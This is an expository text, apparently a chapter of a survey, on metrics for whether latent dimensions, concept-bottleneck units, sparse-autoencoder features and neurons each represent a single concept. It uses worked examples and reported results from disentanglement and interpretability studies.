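Unlike a cluster, which a patch either belongs to or doesn't, a latent dimension has a number for every input. It has no group of active inputs whose purity we could measure, so researchers measure how much information the number gives about a concept.

Much of this research concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstructs the image from them. Training also keeps these numbers close to a simple random distribution. If each dimension follows one property of the images, such as an object's colour or position, researchers call the representation "disentangled" and the properties "factors of variation". Often a program drew the images from known values of these factors, so the factors are concepts with perfect labels.

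### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose 50 of 100 objects are red and 50 are blue, and a dimension is high for 50 of the objects and low for the rest.

| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Low | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Red and blue objects are equally common, so the colour has an entropy (uncertainty) of 1 bit. Once we know the dimension's value, we can guess the colour correctly 90% of the time, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information *I(z; v)* between the dimension *z* and the concept *v* is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be the full 1 bit if "high" always meant red and "low" always meant blue, and zero if each cell of the table held 25 objects. Unlike an ordinary correlation, mutual information also detects a dimension that is near zero for red objects and either very high or very low for blue ones.

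An ideal colour dimension would therefore have 1 bit about colour and none about other concepts.

### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each concept, they find the two dimensions that carry the most information about it and subtract the lower value from the higher:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

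*K* is the number of concepts, and *z₍₁₎* and *z₍₂₎* are the best and second-best dimensions for concept *vₖ*. Dividing by the concept's entropy puts all concepts on the same scale. In dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, for example, horizontal position has 32 values (5 bits) and size has six (2.6 bits).

Chen and colleagues used a gap instead of the highest value alone for two reasons. If a rotation has mixed the dimensions, several of them carry some information about each concept, which makes the gap small. Chen and colleagues also see no need for other dimensions to represent a concept that one dimension already represents reliably.

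But the MIG compares dimensions for each concept, and covariate homogeneity requires the reverse. Suppose that the objects are also round or square, independently of their colour. Dimension 1 has four values, one for each combination of colour and shape, so it carries 1 bit about each. Dimension 2 is random noise and carries no information about either. Both gaps are therefore 1 and the MIG is perfect, although dimension 1 holds two concepts.

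Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 both copy the colour. Each is perfectly homogeneous, but the gap for colour is 1 − 1 = 0.

### Scores that compare concepts

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, now known as DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train one predictor per concept, which receives all the dimensions as input, and record how important each dimension is to each prediction. For dimension *i*, they divide these importances by their sum, which gives a list of shares *Pᵢ*. The dimension's disentanglement is:

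Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

The logarithm in this entropy has base *K*, so *Dᵢ* is 1 if the dimension matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the *Dᵢ*, weighted by each dimension's total importance, so a dimension of pure noise contributes little. Completeness applies the same formula to each dimension's share in predicting one concept, and informativeness is the prediction error.

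Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, use mutual information for a similar score, called modularity:

Modularityᵢ = 1 − Σ mᵢₖ² / [θᵢ² (K − 1)]

Here *θᵢ* is the dimension's highest mutual information with any one concept, and the sum runs over its mutual information *mᵢₖ* with each of the other concepts.

The table gives the scores for several representations of colour and shape if the predictors use two copies of a concept equally. The modularity score excludes the noise dimension.

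| Dimensions | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for colour, one for shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One for both, one of noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two for colour, one for shape | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Two that each encode both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disentanglement and modularity are the scores that fit the definition of covariate homogeneity. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) also lists two extensions of the MIG that add modularity to it, MIG-sup and DCIMIG.

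Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a good representation doesn't have to keep each concept in one dimension. For example, two dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, describe an object's orientation better than a single number does, because 359° is almost the same as 1°. The MIG would penalise this representation for splitting orientation across two dimensions.

Disentanglement and modularity can differ greatly for the same dimension. If colour and shape are the only concepts, a dimension with twice as much information about colour as about shape has a modularity of 0.75. If its importance for colour is also twice its importance for shape, its disentanglement is only 0.08. Both scores also rise with the number of concepts in the vocabulary. A dimension that mixes two concepts equally scores 0 on both when those are the only concepts, but adding eight concepts that it doesn't encode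 raises its disentanglement to 0.70 and its modularity to 0.89.

Another weakness of modularity is that it weights every dimension equally. For example, a noise dimension with an estimated 0.002 bits of information about colour and 0.001 bits about shape gets a modularity of 0.75, even though both estimates are nonzero only because of sampling error.

DCI scores depend on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods of compressing images into ten dimensions, using 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour components. They computed each method's scores once with lasso, a linear predictor that sets many weights to zero, and once with random forests, which combine decision trees.

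| Method | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| β-VAE (a VAE with a stronger penalty on its dimensions) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN (an image generator) | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The dimensions are the same in both columns, but the random forest raises every score by at least 0.16 and removes most of InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE. A published DCI score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the predictor. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds an explicitness score to the framework because how much a predictor can extract depends on its capacity.

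A pure dimension may also carry little information. Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on pictures of video game characters and found that a stronger penalty improved modularity but made it harder for a simple classifier to recover the concepts.

### Fixing or varying one concept

Researchers who control the program that draws the images can change the concepts directly and see which dimensions change. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, fix one concept, such as colour, at a random value and generate a batch of images in which everything else varies. They divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and find the one that varies least within the batch. A dimension that encodes only colour should not vary at all within the batch.

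They repeat this for many batches and assign each dimension to the concept that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is how often this assignment identifies the fixed concept. With *K* concepts, guessing is right 1/K of the time. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, points out that the score can be rescaled so that guessing scores about zero.

In the example with one mixed dimension and one of noise, the mixed dimension usually varies least whether the colour or the shape is fixed, so the score is about 50%, which is chance. With two copies of colour and one dimension for shape, the score is 100%, because both copies identify the right concept. The test therefore detects mixing and doesn't penalise duplicates.

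But the score can miss moderate mixing. Suppose we code each concept as +1 or −1, and that dimension 1 is colour plus half of shape, while dimension 2 is shape plus half of colour. A fifth of each dimension's variance comes from the wrong concept. Dimension 1 still varies least when colour is fixed, and dimension 2 varies least when shape is fixed, so the score is still 100%.

Kim and Mnih designed the test to replace an earlier one by Higgins and colleagues, which compared pairs of images that shared one concept and trained a linear classifier to identify that concept. The earlier test could give a perfect score even if the model had missed one of the concepts. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that scored 100% even though it encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but not orientation. When all three dimensions varied, the classifier labeled orientation as the fixed concept.

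*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) does the reverse, varying one concept while holding the others fixed. This test agreed with visual judgements of disentanglement better than Kim and Mnih's test did. The Interventional Robustness Score, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes, holds one concept fixed and measures how far changes in another can move the representation. The score uses the largest movement, so it is better suited to detecting the moderate mixing in the example.

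All these tests require images in which researchers can control each concept separately. This is easy with drawn shapes but not with photographs of real things, because researchers can't, for example, change a bird's beak and keep the rest of the bird the same.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They used six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each strength. They compared six scores: the MIG, DCI disentanglement, modularity, the test by Higgins and colleagues, the test by Kim and Mnih, and SAP, which resembles the MIG but compares prediction errors.

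All the scores except modularity tended to rank the models similarly. Agreement was strong on dSprites and two of its variants, and mild on the other datasets. It was closest between the two tests that fix a concept, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

The MIG and DCI disentanglement test opposite directions. They probably agree because a rotation in a trained model causes both faults at once, spreading each concept over several dimensions and mixing several concepts in each dimension. If so, the MIG may rank VAEs fairly well, even though a high MIG doesn't prove that any dimension is pure. Modularity may be the exception partly because it gives unused dimensions full weight, and every model had ten dimensions, more than a dataset like dSprites has concepts.

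Agreement between two scores doesn't mean that both are right. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) constructs and scores several artificial representations. Three of those that are not modular by its definition still get a perfect 1.00 on both MIG and DCI disentanglement. Kim and Mnih's test gives two of these three a score of 0.00 and the third a score of 1.00.

### Why labels or assumptions are necessary

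Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. Suppose two independent factors, each following the same bell curve, generate all the images. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and follow that bell curve, but each mixes both factors. A generator that uses the rotated variables can produce exactly the same images, so a learner that sees only the images can't tell which pair generated them.

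The theorem shows that for any independent factors with a probability density, not just those that follow a bell curve, there are infinitely many ways to mix each factor with all the others without changing the distribution. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data. Zheng and colleagues made assumptions of this kind when they required their dimensions of human judgement to be non-negative and sparse.

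Their experiments support this. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest. So two runs of the same method with the same settings can differ greatly in how well their dimensions match concepts.

Researchers also can't easily pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues chose the best settings according to one score on one dataset, retrained with a new random seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score also differed. Measures that need no labels, such as how well the model reconstructs its input, didn't identify the good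 models either.

### Bins, correlated concepts and small samples

Latent dimensions are continuous, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Ridgeway and Mozer divide each dimension's range into 20 bins of equal width and then count the inputs, as in the table of red and blue objects. Researchers still use binning. *GDLAM* (2026), a study of how robots represent actions, uses 20 bins that each hold the same number of inputs. It reports modularity, the MIG and DCI for seven properties of a movement.

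With too little data, binning overestimates the information a dimension carries about a concept. For a binary concept and a dimension of pure noise, 20 bins give an estimate of about 0.14 bits on average from 100 inputs, but about 0.001 bits from 10,000. Wide bins can also hide information, because binning discards all differences within a bin.

A gap near zero may also mean that the dimensions carry almost no information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that MIG and SAP both fail in this case, because the scores of the best and second-best dimensions approach zero together. Reporting the highest mutual information along with the gap would distinguish such a model from one whose dimensions duplicate each other.

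Correlated concepts cause a different error. Suppose that 80% of red objects are round and 80% of blue objects are square, and that one dimension copies the colour and another the shape. The representation is perfect, but the colour dimension has 0.28 bits of information about shape because colour and shape are correlated in the data. This lowers the MIG to 0.72 and modularity to 0.92.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such errors systematically in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They constructed representations whose quality they knew, instead of training models. One score they studied, the MCC, pairs each concept with a different dimension and averages the pairs' correlations. When the concepts were strongly correlated, the MCC reached 0.97 for representations in which every dimension mixed all the concepts.

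DCI disentanglement gave such representations a score near zero. Joshi and colleagues count this as an error, because many theorems guarantee only that a model recovers the concepts up to such a mixture. For covariate homogeneity, a low score is right, since no dimension stands for one concept. DCI did have a fault in another test, where its score dropped even for a perfect representation if one concept completely determined another, as temperature determines a wire's resistance.

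Extra dimensions also distort DCI. As Joshi and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 1.5 to ten times the number of concepts, the disentanglement score of a mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80. This makes it risky to use DCI to compare a small model with a much larger one.

The number of inputs also affects the MCC. In one test with half as many dimensions as inputs, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. The effect may be milder in large models. Joshi and colleagues' formula for noise, √(2 ln m / n), gives only about 0.18 for *m* = 4,096 dimensions and *n* = 500 inputs, although they describe it as a rough lower bound. They recommend always publishing the score of a random representation for comparison.

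### Concept bottleneck models

Training each unit on labels for one concept should solve the problem. A concept bottleneck model does this in its first part, which has one unit for each concept. Its second part predicts the final answer from these units. For example, a bird classifier might first output 0.97 for "hooked beak" and 0.02 for "red wing", then use these values to predict the species.

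Each unit should represent exactly one concept, but its output can be any number between 0 and 1, and small differences can carry other information. For example, the beak unit might output 0.96 for hooked beaks on birds with long legs and 0.98 for hooked beaks on birds with short legs. Both values mean "hooked beak", so the unit's accuracy is perfect, but the second part of the model can use the difference to infer leg length, which is called leakage.

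Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, developed two scores for it. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), they train a small network to predict each concept from each unit. They record its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, in a table with one row per unit and one column per concept. They make a second table by predicting each concept from the true labels of each other concept, and measure the difference:

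OIS = (2/k) · √(Σ (learned AUC − true AUC)²)

The sum runs over all cells of the table, and *k* is the number of concepts. If colour and shape are independent and the colour unit also reveals the shape, one cell is 1 instead of 0.5, so the OIS is 0.5. If the colour itself partly predicts the shape, the second table already includes this, so the score doesn't penalise a pure colour unit. The score also rises if a unit predicts its own concept badly, so a high OIS doesn't always mean leakage.

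The niche impurity score (NIS) detects information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, it removes the units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well the remaining units together predict the concept. It averages the results over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the remaining units predict the concept no better than chance.

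Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not correct for correlated concepts. It can also penalise a unit for noise. If a unit has a correlation of 0.8 with its own concept, it counts as one of the "remaining" units at every threshold above 0.8, even though it predicts the concept well.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first tested the scores on artificial units for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each unit had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 parts, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so the value of a single unit showed which of the five concepts were present.

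| Score | Pure units | Impure units |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 0.047 | 0.226 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 0.663 | 0.724 |
| MIG (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The MIG did not detect the leak at all. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the cause is the estimate of mutual information, which depends on settings such as the choice of bins. Each range covers a twentieth of the scale, so with 20 bins of equal width, all 16 parts of a range would fall into the same bin. Bins with equal numbers of inputs would have split each range into about ten parts and detected some of the leak.

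The OIS also captured only part of the hidden information. Decoding all of it would have produced an OIS of about 0.75, so the small networks apparently missed most of it. A low OIS therefore shows only that a network of that kind couldn't detect a leak.

### What causes impurity in trained models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then applied the scores to trained models. Units limited to values between 0 and 1 were generally purer than units that could take any value, presumably because a wider range leaves more room for other information. Small networks were less pure than large ones, especially when the part that predicts the concepts was small.

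In another experiment, each training image had a background colour that matched its class 75% of the time. The resulting model recognised the concepts in images without this pattern about as well as a model trained on ordinary images, but was much worse at the final task. Its impurity was also higher, which suggests that its units had encoded the background colour along with their concepts. Measuring only concept accuracy would not have revealed this.

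Impurity also affects user corrections. A practical advantage of concept bottleneck models is that an expert can correct a wrong concept value. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts, accuracy increased in the model with limited values but fell sharply in the model with unlimited values, which had higher impurity scores. If the beak unit also carries information about legs, correcting the beak can change the information about legs that the rest of the model receives.

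Training on concept labels didn't always produce pure units. The concept bottleneck model had the lowest impurity of the methods compared. But concept whitening, which also uses labels to align parts of a network with concepts, had an OIS at least as high as that of methods trained without labels.

The impurity scores are still in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but they can miss units that rely on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models that predicted a concept from unrelated parts of the image and still counted as pure on both scores. For example, a "beak" unit could rely on the bird's legs if particular beaks and legs always occurred together. The impurity scores compare only the unit's output with the labels, so the fault would not show unless somebody changed the legs without changing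 the beak.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Newer work returns to mutual information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two measures. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a unit *ĉ* has about the final answer *y*, compared with the true concept *c*:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two units have about each other:

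ICL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

Suppose half of all birds are red, half of the birds of each colour have hooked beaks, and a bird belongs to a certain species exactly when it is red and has a hooked beak. The species then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true colour gives 0.31 bits of information about it. If the colour unit also encodes the beak, it gives all 0.81 bits, so its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62. If the beak unit encodes only the beak, the ICL of the two units is 0.71. Both measures are zero if the colour unit encodes only colour.

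Like the MIG, these measures need an estimate of mutual information for continuous outputs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure on synthetic data with known leakage. The classifier used for the estimate affected how stable the results were, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

Rounding each unit's output to 0 or 1 before predicting the answer can reduce leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an improvised limit on the information passed through. Rounding removes the difference between 0.96 and 0.98 in the beak unit's output, so that difference can no longer reveal the legs, but the unit's mistakes still can. Concept embedding models take the opposite approach and represent each concept with a list of numbers, which leaves more room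 for leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, based on one training run of each.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as the standard model on both measures. The energy-based model's scores are almost perfect only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its units don't need to carry extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any such path around the concepts as a possible source of leakage. By that definition, the energy-based model could have the most leakage, even though its scores are the lowest in the table.

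## Do units in current models stand for one concept each?

Until recently, most researchers thought that the neurons of large networks usually mix several concepts. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, pointed to a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. In October and November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that neurons in language models mix concepts much less than this. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "unit" and "concept".

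### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. For example, a layer of four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair of neurons.

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
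| Beak | 1 and 2 |
| Leg | 1 and 3 |
| Wheel | 1 and 4 |
| Violin | 2 and 3 |
| Boat | 2 and 4 |
| Cloud | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 is active for beaks, legs and wheels, so its purity is 1/3 if all the concepts are equally common. The layer as a whole still identifies each concept when only one is present. But a beak and a cloud together activate all four neurons, as do a leg and a boat, so the layer can't distinguish the two pairs. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time.

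A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the six concepts from the four neurons. Its beak feature could add up the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtract 1, and replace negative results with zero. It would then be active only when both neurons are. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the general form:

z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

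Here *e* is the list of activations, *z* is a longer list of features, and *ê* is the reconstruction of *e*. The function σ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to make *ê* close to *e* while keeping few features active.

This objective doesn't refer to human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for interpretability but don't guarantee it. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the features are homogeneous.

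### Scoring units without labels

Sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, far more than any annotated dataset has concepts. Pach and colleagues' Monosemanticity Score, from 2025, avoids annotations by testing whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, describe it as a weighted average of similarities. A separate image network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector. If the weight of each pair of images is the product of their activations, the score is:

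MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. *aᵢ* is the feature's activation on image *i*, scaled from 0 to 1, and *sᵢⱼ* is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images *i* and *j*. Suppose a feature has activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two beaks and 0.2 on a leg.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Beak 1 and beak 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Beak 1 and leg | 0.3 | 0.20 |
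| Beak 2 and leg | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The score is 0.83/1.16, or 0.71. If the leg's activation were 1.0, the score would fall to 0.48. Weak activations on the wrong concept therefore lower the score only a little, whereas purity would count the leg as a full error in both cases.

The score depends heavily on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images in three encoders and found 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A feature active on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. A score of 0.5 could mean no consistency or a great deal, so it is hard to interpret without the encoder's average.

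Filus and Pokuciński's own measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no separate encoder. It describes each image by the set of autoencoder features active on it. A feature is active if its activation is above its average during training. The similarity of two images is the IoU of their sets of active features. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images on which it is active.

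Suppose a beak feature is active on three photographs. The other active features are "feathers" and "branch" on the first, "feathers" and "sky" on the second, and "glass" and "carpet" on the third, which shows a stuffed bird in a museum. The similarities between pairs of photographs are 2/4, 1/5 and 1/5, so the feature scores 0.30, although every photograph shows a beak.

The example shows that the score depends on a concept's usual surroundings. Filus and Pokuciński intend this, because they expect a selective feature for bird wings to be active alongside beaks and feathers. But this dependence can lower the score of a feature for "red", since red cars and red apples have little else in common. A feature that mixes the beaks and legs of birds might score well, because the rest of the photograph is similar whether the feature responds to beaks or legs.

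They tested both scores on 18 autoencoders for each of the three image networks. When each network served as its own encoder, CLIP had the highest Monosemanticity Score in all 18 settings. On the Tversky score, CLIP led in 13 and BLIP2 in five, and the gaps were smaller. For DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores across features was above 0.75 in 16 settings. Some features still ranked differently on the two scores. One feature's strongest images mixed animals, textures, boats and food, and its Tversky score was only 0.05. Its Monosemanticity Score was nevertheless higher than that of a feature for islands and musical instruments, which had a Tversky score of 0.12.

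A high value on either score shows that the images are similar according to a model, but it doesn't identify a concept. The images could be similar because of a texture, a camera angle or something that people wouldn't notice. Both scores also ignore the images on which the feature is inactive, so they don't measure coverage.

Chiaburu and colleagues tried to get closer to human concepts by having a language model name each feature. They divided images into patches, and a captioning model described each patch. A language model was given the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and guessed the concept. A language model then predicted the activations on five other strongly activating images and five random ones, using only that guess and the new images' captions. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

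They checked this procedure in a user study and compared it with standard measures, including sparsity, reconstruction quality and the Monosemanticity Score. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the new score. This is a serious problem for claims that one vision autoencoder is more interpretable than another, since the ranking may depend on the measure.

### Comparing units with labelled concepts

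*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of two language models with autoencoder features on labelled text. In this paper, a "neuron" is one coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The labels included parts of speech, kinds of names, emotions and news topics.

Each concept has a set of 80 units with the highest average activation for it, and the overlap is the share of these units that appear in every concept's set. With four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and about 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 features. An autoencoder with 65,000 features had less overlap on every dataset.

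This measure can count a unit as mixed just because its activations are generally large, which puts it near the top for every concept. Network Dissection avoids this by giving each unit its own threshold. The measure could also count a pure "sport" unit as mixed, because sports writing contains nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. Their separability score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

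D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

*JSD* is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the *k* separate distributions. *D* is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. When the concepts are equally common, *JSD* equals the mutual information between the activation and the concept. The dimension that separated red from blue objects in the earlier example had 0.53 bits of mutual information, so its separability would be √0.53, or 0.73.

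| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The features did better than the neurons on every dataset, but they were far from perfect. The score is the square root of the share of information a unit has about the concept, so a unit with a score of 0.60 has only 36% of the information needed to identify it.

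Two details of the score also complicate the comparison. A unit whose activations all belong to one concept automatically gets a 1. This favours rare features, since a feature active on only one sentence can't be active on two concepts. A unit with low activations for nouns, medium ones for verbs and high ones for adjectives could also score close to 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept that such a unit may count as monosemantic because its activation values separate the concepts. But used as a detector, it would have poor purity because it is active on all three.

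Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, took a much finer vocabulary from HowNet, an expert-written knowledge base that describes word meanings with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. Each sememe applies to a set of entities. Hu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two Gemma models and a Llama model, and called the resulting features "atoms". For each sememe, they looked for the atom for which the entities that activated it best matched the sememe's entities, measured by F1.

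Only about 1% of the sememes had an atom that matched them completely. Most needed a combination of more than six atoms, often from different layers. The combinations had a much higher F1 than the best single atoms, mainly because they covered more of the entities without lowering purity. Sememes with more entities tended to need more atoms.

Some improvement is expected, because Hu and colleagues chose each combination for its F1. They checked whether searching more layers produced better scores by chance, and found almost no relationship. Some apparent errors were also gaps in HowNet, because the atom was active on a suitable entity that the experts had not listed.

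The result is stronger evidence against one-to-one matching than against covariate homogeneity, because an atom that is active on only some of a sememe's entities can still be perfectly pure. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer pieces of meaning that combine into human concepts.

### Feature absorption

One reason a pure feature may have poor coverage is what Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. In their work on spelling, a feature for words that begin with "s" could be inactive on "short" because the autoencoder had a separate feature for that word.

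The pressure to use few features explains this. Suppose an autoencoder has a beak feature and a pelican feature, and eight of the 20 beak patches show pelicans. Reconstructing a pelican's beak would normally take both features. But if the pelican feature's output includes the beak direction, the beak feature can stay inactive. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature, so training favours this solution.

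Some autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features. Absorption also reduces this penalty, as merging similar dimensions did in Zheng and colleagues' model of human judgements.

After absorption, the beak feature is active on only 12 of the 20 beak patches. Its purity is still 1, but its coverage has fallen to 0.6. Anyone who uses the feature to search for beaks will miss every pelican. The pelican feature now also supplies part of the model's information about beaks, which its label doesn't show.

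Scores based on similarity can even rise with absorption. Once a "beak" feature no longer responds to pelicans, the remaining beaks probably look more alike, which raises its Monosemanticity Score. Larger autoencoders have more room for specific features such as "pelican", so they may separate concepts better while each general feature covers fewer cases. Absorption may also be one reason why Hu and colleagues needed so many atoms for most sememes.

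### Splitting a neuron into its parts

A sparse autoencoder learns new features that reconstruct the network's activations imperfectly. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each mixed neuron into several subunits that add up exactly to the original.

The method assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different units in the previous layer. For each of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, it calculates each earlier unit's contribution by multiplying the unit's activation by its weight. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and builds a subunit for each group. A weight that clearly belongs to one group goes to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the other weights equally.

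Suppose a neuron adds twice the activation of a fur detector, twice that of a string detector, and that of a brightness detector. A bright photograph of a dog activates the fur and brightness detectors by 1 each, so the neuron's value is 3. After the split, the dog subunit has the fur weight and half the brightness weight, so its value is 2.5. The violin subunit has the string weight and the other half of the brightness weight, so its value is 0.5. The sum is still 3, so the rest of the network is unaffected.

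Bağcı and colleagues tested this on the last layer of DINOv2, an image network. Their coherence score measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit are to each other in the network's own representation. Their simulation score measures how well a single concept, used as a unit's description, predicts that unit's activation across the whole dataset. Higher is better in every column.

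| Units | Coherence | Simulation | Reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 |

Two of the autoencoders had less coherent features than the neurons they were meant to improve on, so training a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee purer units, and neither does choosing a particular type. In Hu and colleagues' tests, mostly on language models, JumpReLU was among the best designs at keeping features distinguishable from each other, which correlated with how consistent their meanings were.

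The low simulation scores suggest that even the best subunits are hard to describe with one concept when weak activations are included. Bağcı and colleagues also acknowledge that subunits of different neurons may duplicate each other and that many subunits have negative values. Still, the result shows that the network's connections contain much of the information needed to separate a neuron's concepts.

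### The case for single neurons

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that there is less to separate than researchers thought. The essay counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

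Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture, although each step is obviously connected to the one before.

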